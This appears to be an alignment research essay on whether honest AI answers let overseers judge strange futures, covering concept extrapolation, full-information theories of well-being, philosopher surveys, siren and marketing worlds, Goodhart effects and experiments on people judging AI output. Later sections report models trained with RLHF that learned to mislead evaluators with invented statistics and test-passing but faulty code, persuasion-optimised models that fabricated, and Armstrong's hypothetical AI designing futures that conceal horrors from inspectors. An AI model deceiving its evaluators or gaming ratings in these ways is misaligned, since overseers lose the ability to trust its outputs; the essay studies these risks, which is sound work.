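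Even matching causes and effects might not be enough, because different things can have the same structure. An unlabelled model of the solar system could be mistaken for an early model of the atom. History helps to settle what words refer to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others learned it from them. Developers could similarly watch for when the predictor first represents diamonds during training, then follow that representation as the network grows. Interpretability specialists could also label small parts of the network directly, and the reporter could learn from their labels.

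All of this would take a lot of work, and some of it may not be possible with current tools. But the objection seems to be about how much evidence training uses, and nobody has to make a value judgment to learn that "diamond" doesn't refer to a lamp. "Miasma" is different because foul air and infection both have a long connection with the word, and either would make a reasonably simple dictionary entry. Evidence that rules out the absurd translations could still leave both.

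### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called it "model splintering" when a concept's usual features stop occurring together. In a 2020 post, he described how an AI's goal can become unclear when the AI moves from one imperfect model to another, because the features that defined the goal no longer identify the same things. Someone then has to extend the concept to cases it was not made for.

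Death is an example. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person whose brain had stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart stopped within minutes, so doctors seldom needed to decide which of these events was death. Hospitals then began using mechanical ventilators, which could keep a patient's lungs and heart going after the whole brain had permanently stopped.

The old concept did not settle whether such a patient was dead. Rules based on the heart and on the brain would have given the same answer in almost every earlier case, but they gave different answers in this one. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. It gave practical reasons, including the burden these patients placed on families and hospitals, and disputes over taking organs for transplant. Many countries now accept some version of the brain rule. New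 Jersey law exempts people whose religious beliefs reject it, so the same patient can be legally dead in one American state and alive in another.

Suppose someone in 1940 had asked an honest AI whether a patient in its forecast of 1970 was dead. The AI could have said that his heart was beating, his brain had stopped and he would never wake up. But people in 1940 had not settled whether the word "dead" applied to such a patient, and a "yes" or "no" would have hidden this.

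A more ambitious reporter could warn people when an answer depends on a distinction they have not yet drawn. Before answering, it would consider the ways people might later make a word such as "dead" more precise. If the answer was the same under all of them, it would give that answer. If "dead" was right under some and wrong under others, it would give the warning. This would be an improvement, but a very advanced AI might have to give the warning so often that people stopped finding it useful. People would also still have to choose a definition.

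The AI could choose for them by predicting how they would refine the word and answering in the refined sense. The answer could seem honest and still mislead them. The person in 1940 would hear that the patient was dead and picture a cold body, even though the patient was warm and his chest was rising and falling.

### Does a learned concept of flourishing extend safely?

With death, doctors and lawmakers could argue about new cases as they came up. Some proposals for aligning AI would leave much more of this work to the AI. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses one of his own, for a future kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns somewhat as brains do. Developers would find the AI's learned concept of "human flourishing", make it the AI's strongest desire, and prevent later training from weakening it.

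Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this plan, mainly because of what he and Armstrong call concept extrapolation. He thinks of a concept as a loose bundle of associations that changes as its owner learns. A new situation may fit some associations well and others badly. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The man might be happier and freer afterwards, but he might also lose his friends and most of what he had lived for.

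People who are unsure whether a strange future contains "human flourishing" think it over and keep noticing how they feel about it. Byrnes argues that this makes the concept seem more dependable than it is. The phrase is largely another way of saying "good", so people use all their moral reasoning to judge whether the future seems good to them, and the concept then seems to extend correctly. An AI without human social instincts could consult only the pattern it had learned, and Byrnes expects that it could make surprisingly blatant mistakes.

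He expects the objection that language models already answer questions about strange futures quite well. He thinks those futures aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new situation would be as unfamiliar to them as today's world would have been to an ancient Egyptian.

Two commenters on the post were more optimistic about what AIs learn. One pointed out that Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, could already reason carefully about fairly unfamiliar cases. This commenter thought that much of morality comes from culture, which an AI can learn from text. They argued that instinct alone is a poor guide, because people lived beside slaves for thousands of years and mostly did not object. They would rather have the world ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human.

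The other commenter guessed that after a day's thought, Byrnes's moral judgments about the future would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. The commenter thought it about 70 per cent likely that, with much longer reflection, most people would end up close to Byrnes, and closer to him than to Claude.

Byrnes replied to the first commenter that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument "kinda wrong". He agreed that present language models are basically fine, and thought this was mostly because they imitate human writing. But he expects later AIs to rely less on imitation and more on learning from rewards, and perhaps not to imitate people at all. He also thought that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, pointing out that no movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

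So the disagreement is partly about which AIs will matter. The commenters seem to have the stronger case for models trained on human writing, since these models handle many unusual moral questions sensibly, but it is less clear how much this shows about situations that people have never written about. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a post about Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, adds that agreement about today's world is weak evidence about a future that Claude has searched hard to improve by its own standards. In such a future, a small difference between two concepts could matter a great deal.

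The danger may also depend on how capable the AI is. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously the worry that strange, inhuman drives could lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar situations, but finds it less troubling than the best-known pessimists do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses another approach, which is to give AIs something like human social instincts. One risk it lists is that the AI might end up with the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests it cares about.

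Wentworth's natural abstractions would help only partly. Byrnes points out that judging a new technology means judging the world after people adopt it, and the natural concepts of that world may differ from today's. So even an AI that shared all our current concepts might still have to extend them.

The example of the ancient Egyptian is also a problem for both sides. The first commenter observed that our morality would probably look bad to him, since we neglect the worship of Ra. Perhaps he would come to agree with us if he thought about it for long enough, but we would be inclined to believe that whether or not it was true. Scientists could eventually show what had been making people ill when they blamed miasma, but it is much less clear what anyone could discover to show whether he or we had extended the idea of a good life correctly.

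## Alien life and copied minds: full information without a verdict

The ancient Egyptian could learn everything about our lives and still not know what to think of them. People judging a strange future might be in the same position. Alien life and copied minds are clear examples, because an honest AI hides no physical fact about either.

In one case, the AI plans to seed the seas of forty lifeless planets with an alien organism. People could otherwise settle these planets. The organism grows in reefs as big as cathedrals, which live for about nine thousand years. If the overseers ask, the AI can tell them what a reef eats and how it reproduces. It can also say that a damaged reef pulls in its fronds and avoids the current that hurt it, and that neighbouring reefs exchange chemical signals that grow more complicated over the centuries. It can describe all of this down to the molecules.

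The overseers still have to decide whether a reef's life matters morally. It would help to know whether a reef feels anything, but the AI's world-model may not include this. The AI can predict everything a reef does from the chemistry, so its training doesn't require it to represent any feelings the reef may have. A reef might also feel something unlike pleasure or pain, and people would then have to decide how much that feeling matters. Christiano and colleagues use an alien form of life as an example of something people may not yet have the concepts to judge.

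In the other future, most of the people in a city have gone to a clinic where a machine scans the brain so finely that it destroys it. A computer then runs a working copy. One of these people was Ruth, a retired music teacher. Her brother, who refused to go, can get honest answers to a long list of questions:

- Does the copy remember the house they grew up in? (Yes, as well as Ruth did.)
- Would it make the choices Ruth would have made? (Nearly always.)
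- Did the clinic change anything on purpose? (No.)
- What happened to her body? (The clinic cremated it.)
- Will the copy say it is glad she went? (Yes, whenever he asks.)
- How long will the computers run? (At least two thousand years.)

Asking about causes exposed the doubles and the faked footage, but it does not help him here, because everyone already knows the very unusual reason the copy resembles Ruth. He wants to know whether his sister survived, and whether two thousand years in a computer were worth giving up her body for.

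Deciding whether Ruth survived may not settle whether she chose well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival is not what matters most. A person might reasonably be content for someone with her memories and plans to carry on, even if that was not strictly her. So Ruth's brother could believe that she died at the clinic and still think she chose well.

### What you would want if you knew everything

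Many philosophers have defended a theory on which enough information would settle some of these questions. According to this full-information theory, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all about her options. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why actual wants are a poor guide. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else may have no desire to eat pineapple simply because he has never tasted it. Sobel traces the theory to John Stuart Mill, who thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. Later supporters include Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

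Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant facts. Railton's version works more like advice. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states it as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The second "want" is needed because what he wants for himself may differ from what he wants for me. He has no use for a French dictionary, since he already knows all the words, but he might well want me to have one.

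Under the theory, Ruth's informed self needs an accurate idea of what each life would be like to live, as well as the facts about it. Her informed wants are supposed to make a life good for her, rather than being evidence that it is good for some other reason.

If the theory is right, a question about value becomes a question of fact, though an unusual one. Before going to the clinic, Ruth could ask the AI which life she would want for herself if she fully understood both. An AI with a good enough model of her might be able to answer honestly. But she would have to accept the theory first, and the AI's honesty gives her no reason to. The theory also assumes that the life in the computer would be hers, which her brother doubts.

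A full-information theory is less use for the reefs, because it is about what is good for someone who wants things, and nobody knows whether a reef wants anything. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar theory for value in general, which says that something is a value if we would value it after becoming as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible. His theory is also hard to apply to the reefs, because it is hard to see how anyone could imagine being one.

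### Could one judge know enough?

Sobel is also one of the theory's best-known critics. In *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, Asarnow describes him as both a defender and a critic of subjectivism, the broader view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach cannot work. Gwern's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument around two ways a judge might learn what many different lives are like.

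If the judge lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, she would not experience the later ones as their owners would. For example, a woman might have spent her whole life happily on a small island, partly because she doesn't know what she is missing. A judge who remembers living in nine great cities cannot find out what that contentment is like.

Alternatively, the judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would live each life properly, but she would form opinions in each. For example, she might think on an island that no life could be better, and later, as a surgeon in a capital city, think that people on islands were wasting their time. When her memories returned, she would have both opinions and still need some way to choose between them.

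Connie Rosati published two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. One starts from an attraction of the theory, that it ties a person's good to her motivations. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) asks why a person would take an interest in her own good if it had nothing to do with her motivations. Rosati argues that full information can break this connection. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To grasp how uncomfortable she makes them, her fully informed adviser must be able to empathise with them. But the woman may have no empathy herself, so she may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

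Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Suppose the choice is between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they already have a character that suits it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

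Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also suggests a more modest theory that might escape her objections, in which the adviser knows everything the person herself could know. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the objection about motivation by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. In a doctoral thesis that Gwern summarises, Anton Tupa goes further and denies that a judge has to know what a life is like from the inside, since knowing enough facts about it could suffice.

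Norlin's version would suit an honest AI quite well, because the AI could tell Ruth everything she was able to take in. But it makes what is good for her depend on her abilities. If she could never understand what life in a computer would be like, her informed wants would be little help in deciding whether to choose it. Shemmer finds a related difficulty in Railton's theory. My informed self cannot reasonably want me to want something unless I could rationally come to want it, and whether I could depends on what my informed self could reliably convey to me.

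Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, since his argument needs a judge who never makes a mistake and no moral system could provide one. Stephen Campbell, in a master's thesis, similarly thinks a rough ranking of lives is good enough. But a ranking can be roughly right only if there is a right answer for it to approximate. On the full-information theory, the informed judge's preferences make an answer right, so if she gives two conflicting verdicts, no further fact makes one of them more accurate.

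David Enoch made much the same point in 2005 with the example of a watch. We keep a watch in good order because we want it to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to charge the battery. Enoch asked why we would inform people's desires unless we think those desires are meant to match a good that already exists.

Sobel answered that information ensures people desire the real options and not a mistaken picture of them. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste had spoiled the first one. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows her favourite in advance.

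This is a good reply to Enoch, but it works best for choices like the one between ice cream flavours. As Norlin explains in setting out Rosati's argument, a person has the same tastes after eating liquorice ice cream as she would have had after eating peach. Some other choices change what a person enjoys and cares about, and going to the clinic might be one of them.

### A forecast of your own satisfaction

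The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of a fruit unlike any they know. Some also change what people care about most. Having a first child can do both, and so could becoming a vampire, Paul's most famous example.

A standard way to make a decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total:

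expected value of action *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of *p*(*o* | *a*) × *v*(*o*)

Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience often cannot fill in *v*, because *v* depends on what the outcome will be like for them, which they cannot imagine. She does not think this is true of every new experience, since people can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without trying it.

Paul objects to basing such a choice on the reports of people who have already made it. Parents can describe parenthood, and in her story everyone who has become a vampire recommends it, but she argues that their reports may not apply to you and that going by them means giving up the attempt to choose from your own point of view. The vampires' enthusiasm may also result from having become vampires. She suggests that people could instead ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life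 is like.

An honest AI can improve on other people's reports by forecasting for the particular person who has to choose. Suppose it tells a couple that if they have a child, they will be more tired and quarrel more for four years, but will then both be happier than if they had stayed childless. They still do not know what parenthood feels like, but they know roughly how much they will like it, just as someone can know that a film will make her laugh without knowing the jokes. For many ordinary decisions, such a forecast seems to answer the part of Paul's argument about missing knowledge.

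It does not answer the part about changing what people care about. Suppose the AI predicts how Ruth, if she stays at home, and the copy, if she goes, would rate the two lives out of ten. The numbers are only an illustration:

| Who is judging | Life in Ruth's body | Life in the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if she stays | 7 | 2 |
| The copy, if she goes | 3 | 9 |

All four forecasts may be honest. Ruth would prefer her body by five points, and the copy would prefer the computer by six. If Ruth goes to the clinic because the copy would be more satisfied with its life (9) than she would be with hers (7), she assumes that a point means the same to both of them and that she should give the copy's standards as much weight as her own. The AI could predict everything either of them would ever say or do without telling her whether to accept those assumptions.

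In this example, each judge is at least happy with the life she has. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* starts from a worse case, in which you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. A forecast of your later preferences is then a reason against whichever option you choose. Bykvist argues that the difficulty goes beyond finding a stable standard, and that a theory that bases well-being on both preferences and desires risks contradicting itself.

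Copied minds also raise a problem that parents do not. The copy will remember lying down in the scanner and waking up in the computer, so it will say that it survived. But it has these memories because the machine copied Ruth's brain accurately, and it would have them whether or not Ruth died. Its testimony is therefore no evidence either way. An AI that told Ruth "you will be very happy there" would be assuming that she would survive, which is what she most wanted to know. A careful AI would say that the copy will report being happy.

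### Philosophers who know the facts

One way to see how far facts settle such questions is to ask people who have thought about them for years. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from late 2020 in which they invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions on 100 topics. Of these, 1,785 finished it. One question was about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, and another was about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

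| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |

Ruth's brother holds the majority view on uploading, but he should not take much reassurance from these numbers. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they do not offer their results as a guide to the truth. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers they invited finished the survey, and only about a thousand of those answered the question on uploading, many of them because they chose to answer extra questions.

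The philosophers may also have imagined different facts, because the question on uploading did not specify whether the emulation would be conscious. In the same survey, 43.7 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, on which a person continues through things like her memories and character, but only 27.5 per cent thought a person would survive uploading. Some of the difference may come from philosophers who doubted that a computer could have a mind, which would be a disagreement about the facts. The teletransporter case does not raise that doubt, because it produces an ordinary living body with a working brain. Philosophers split more evenly about that case, so at least some of their disagreement probably does not depend on doubts about computers.

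There is little sign in Bourget and Chalmers's surveys that more time to think is enough to bring philosophers to agree. Among philosophers who took both the 2009 survey and the one eleven years later, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. Individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, though, and none of them had an honest AI to talk to.

The survey is also relevant to the reefs, because it included a question about which groups have some conscious members. Of the respondents, 65.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards including fish, 34.5 per cent flies and 24.2 per cent worms. For future AI systems, 39.2 per cent said yes and 26.8 per cent said no, but that was two years before ChatGPT, and opinions about AI may well have changed since. The answers about flies are more useful here because biologists have now mapped every connection in a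 fruit fly's brain, yet it is not obvious that anyone could learn from a complete wiring diagram whether the fly feels anything. Philosophers who agreed about whether flies are conscious could still disagree about how much a fly's life matters.

### The same facts in a different order

People can also reach different conclusions from the same facts for reasons they would probably reject. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person read two stories about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one, someone flips a switch to send the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a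 trapdoor.

Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came after the push. The share of participants who gave both actions the same rating was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push did.

Philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics and those who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases, were about as sensitive to the order as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the story, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

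Wording made an even larger difference. In another story, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the outcomes to some participants as people saved and to others as deaths. They did the same with a similar story about a nuclear accident. In whichever of these stories they read first, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79 per cent did when they were described as deaths.

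Some of this may be more reasonable than it looks. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, they would expect the same pattern in the second story each person read, but they did not find it.

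The experiment shows that people can judge badly even when they have all the relevant facts. Before describing the clinic to Ruth, the AI might describe a patient whose brain doctors replace one cell at a time, or a scanner that leaves the original person alive beside her copy. Both descriptions could be completely true, but people who heard about the gradual replacement first might well be more willing to go to the clinic. The experiment didn't test this, but it used familiar cases, on which philosophers had the best chance of judging consistently.

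It does not show that longer discussion is useless, because the participants spent only a minute or two on each case and had nobody to argue with. Their opinions about general principles were also steadier than their ratings of particular cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had found that the order of the stories substantially affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The later experiment did not find this effect for the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The two psychological results are compatible with the boxcar case having a right answer, which people would find more reliably if they could ignore the order of the stories.

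### Why the facts might not be enough

People who know all the facts about Ruth or the reefs might still not know what to think, which could have at least three explanations. They may lack moral knowledge, their concepts may be too vague, or there may be nothing more to know.

If people lack moral knowledge, then the reefs either matter or they do not, and nobody has worked out which. People who watched dogs attack a chained bear for entertainment may have lacked moral knowledge in a similar way. They could see that the bear was in pain, so they did not obviously lack any fact about bears. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey would allow for this explanation, since 62.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, while 26.1 per cent favoured anti-realism. Better arguments and new concepts might help people learn the answer, but an honest AI could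 tell them only if it had also worked out the answer.

Some of the disagreement about Ruth seems more likely to come from vague concepts. Until now, a person's body, memories and stream of experience have always gone together, so people never had to decide which of these the word "survive" referred to. The clinic separates them, much as ventilators separated a beating heart from a working brain. If so, the AI has already told Ruth's brother everything, including that her body is gone and her memories remain, and whether to call that survival is up to people.

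That might satisfy a lawyer who has to decide who owns Ruth's house, but it would not do much to help Ruth decide whether to be afraid the night before her appointment. If a committee announced that "survive" now covered copies, she would have no more reason to look forward to waking up than before. She may believe that there is a further fact about whether she will be the one who wakes, as 14.9 per cent of the philosophers were inclined to think. If she doesn't, she still has to decide how much it matters to her that her memories continue without her brain, and she can't settle that by defining "survive".

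There may also be no moral fact to know. If so, one overseer might care about any living thing that tries to avoid harm, while another cares only about creatures that feel, and neither would be mistaken. Subjectivists like Sobel fall between this view and moral realism. They think there are truths about what is good for Ruth, but that these depend on what she herself would want, so the same life might be good for her and bad for her brother. The AI could still correct the overseers' mistakes about reefs and point out where their opinions conflict. They would then need a fair way to decide together, such as seeding twenty of the planets and settling the other twenty.

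People can sometimes tell whether a vague word is causing a disagreement by discussing the question without it. If Ruth and her brother stop arguing over "survive" and then agree about whether she should go, the word was probably causing most of their disagreement, but if they still disagree, something else is causing it.

It is much harder to tell missing moral knowledge from the absence of any moral fact. Suppose people argue about the reefs for three hundred years and then agree that the reefs matter. They may have discovered a moral fact, or they may only have come to care about the same things. An honest AI could predict the agreement, and even the arguments that led to it, without being able to determine which had happened. The overseers might prefer to leave the planets empty until they were sure, but if the reefs do matter, waiting could leave forty seas lifeless for three hundred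 years.

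## Futures selected because people rate them highly

The overseers thinking about the reefs had one plan to judge. An AI could instead compare millions of plans, predict how people would rate the future each one leads to, and propose the plan with the highest predicted rating. That would make the overseers' job harder, even if they knew as much about the selected future as they did about the reefs.

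Suppose a surveyor's house valuations are usually wrong by about £20,000, and are too high as often as too low. His valuation is a fair guide to a house that someone has inherited, because it played no part in choosing the house. But if a buyer has him value 500 houses and buys the one that looks like the biggest bargain, she will probably get one that he overvalued, perhaps because he missed some damp. He is as accurate as before, but the houses he overvalues are more likely to look like the biggest bargain.

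### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong described two kinds of future that a search like this could select. He first imagined an evil AI that can only design futures and show them to people, who approve or reject them. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but conceals something terrible. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection can cover, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things. Armstrong then argued that if siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures may find one that nobody designed, even without an evil AI.

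A "marketing world" is selected because everything in it helps to get a high rating. It has no hidden horror, but it may be poor in every other way. Armstrong pointed out that happy people do not go around announcing their happiness in case someone is watching. A future full of people who did might well be rated higher than a better future.

Honest answers would expose most siren worlds if someone asked the right question. Suppose a cheerful city runs on computers that contain millions of copied minds in constant pain. The overseers can find this out by asking whether anything in this future is suffering. But if they have never heard of copied minds, they may ask only about the people in the city, and honest answers about those people will not reveal the suffering in the computers. A more ambitious reporter that also reported, unasked, anything the overseers would object to would mostly solve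 this problem.

People could rate some terrible futures highly even with honest access to the AI's world-model. Those who once enjoyed bear-baiting, for example, would have approved of a future full of it even if they had known exactly what it involved.

Honest answers would expose some marketing worlds but not others. If the people who say they are happy are puppets, the overseers can find out by asking the AI why they smile. But suppose the overseers, who rate the futures, are deeply moved when a parent and child make up after years of not speaking. The highest-rated future might then be one where families quarrel unusually often, stay apart for decades and make up in old age. The overseers can learn how many families do this and what the years apart are like, but they may still give the reunions too much weight and the lonely years too little, even by their own standards. Honest answers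 wouldn't correct this, because the overseers would already know the facts.

Armstrong also worried that studying a siren world might change what the inspector values, which is a separate danger.

### How much honest answers help

A simple model shows how much of the problem comes from missing facts. Let V be a future's true value by the standard in question, F the error people make because they lack facts, and J the error they make in judging the facts they have. The rating is then

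R = V + F + J

Suppose V, F and J are independent, and each is normally distributed across the futures in the search, with mean 0 and variance 1. A future with a true value of 1 is then one standard deviation better than average.

The variances of independent quantities add, so R has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated future has an expected rating of 4.86 × 1.73, or about 8.4. Since V, F and J have the same distribution and count equally towards the rating, each contributes a third of it on average, and the expected true value is about 2.8.

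If honest answers remove F, the standard deviation of the ratings falls to √2. The expected rating is then 4.86 × 1.41, or about 6.9, and V and J each contribute half. Without either error, the rating equals the true value.

| Errors in the ratings | Expected rating of the winner | Its true value | Its factual error | Its judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and judgment | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
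| Judgment only | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| None | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |

Honest answers raise the expected true value by about 0.6, roughly 30 per cent of the true value lost to the two errors together. They also raise the top-rated future's expected judgment error, from 2.8 to 3.4. Because factual mistakes can no longer raise a future's rating, the top-rated future must get its high rating from true value and misjudgment, and on average it has more of both. Half of its rating would still be error, though people might trust the rating more because they had checked every fact behind it.

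These figures hold if the two kinds of error are equally large, but errors of judgment are probably larger for unfamiliar futures. If J had a variance of 4, honest answers would raise the expected true value by only about 0.2, from about 2.0 (4.86/√6) to about 2.2 (4.86/√5).

In this model, though, searching more futures always improves the expected true value of the one rated highest. With both errors present, that value is about 1.9 for the best-rated of a thousand futures and 2.8 for the best-rated of a million. The improvement holds even for people who take the ratings at face value, although the future they chose would badly disappoint them.

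### When a few errors are enormous

That conclusion depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Two men whose heights add up to four metres are probably both very tall. But if two men own £100 million between them, the likeliest explanation is that one is very rich and the other is not. Wealth has what statisticians call a heavy tail. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

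e^(*cx*) × Pr(X > *x*) → ∞ for every *c* > 0

If judgment errors are like wealth, a future with an extraordinary rating probably has an enormous error and an ordinary true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They assumed that V and X are independent, that X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and that V has a sufficiently lighter one. If people accept only futures whose rating V + X is at least *t*, then

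E[V | V + X ≥ *t*] → E[V] as *t* → ∞

As people raise the rating they require, the average true value of the futures they accept approaches that of futures picked at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the true value V has no upper limit, the expected V of the accepted futures grows without limit.

This can matter well before the limit. Suppose honest answers have removed F, and J has Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is still 1. This is a standard heavy-tailed distribution, in which most errors are modest but a few are huge. The table gives the expected true value of the best-rated future:

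| Futures searched | Normal judgment errors | Heavy-tailed judgment errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed rating errors, the best-rated of a million futures has an expected rating of about 81 but an expected true value of about 0.06. People would do much better to choose the best-rated of only a hundred futures.

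It is not clear whether people's errors about the future are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. Developers use these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model to get higher predicted ratings. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, and the researchers found nothing extreme when they deliberately searched for text with very high rewards. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots, but it is little evidence of how people would judge a civilisation.

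The independence assumption is also doubtful. In a siren world, the error is enormous because the true value is terrible. Even errors that average zero can cause problems if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues imagine raters who make large errors only about futures within one standard deviation of the average and judge all others perfectly. Very high ratings then go mostly to these middling futures. They say the expected true value approaches 0 as ratings rise, but the limit works out at 1, the top of the range where the raters make errors. With either limit, demanding higher ratings eventually stops raising the expected true value.

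### Experiments on people judging AI output

Experimenters have tested people's judgment of AI output mostly on questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They paid 35 freelancers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could read the story or write their own tests for the program, and were not told whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

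The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often, including far more of the wrong ones. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators approved, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
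| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Some of the trained models invented convincing statistics. Others wrote tangled programs that passed every test an evaluator thought of but failed on harder cases.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding plausible. When the three researchers supplied the full story, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. The original study's first author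 told them that the reward model's information had been limited deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people, but their criticism is a good reason not to use the original numbers to estimate what ordinary training does. Their result also fits the model above, in which supplying missing facts makes a high rating a better sign of quality. With the full story available, giving the right answer seems to have become a good way to earn a high reward.

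More recent work suggests the underlying worry was reasonable. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), experimenters rewarded language models only for how far they shifted people's beliefs, and the models became much more likely to use misleading strategies, including fabrication. Better guidance and a reward that accounted for the model's methods reduced the use of these strategies, and could even make the models more persuasive.

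Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether AI could help people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences where an AI checker was least confident, people were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent when they saw the evidence the checker had found. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the checker was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. In a later round, more practised raters gained nothing from the evidence, and they became less accurate when they saw everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence.

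In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After questioning it, they were right 71 per cent of the time, but would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's original answer. People who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even wrong ones.

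In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate between AIs raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The experimenters also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was smaller and far from statistically significant.

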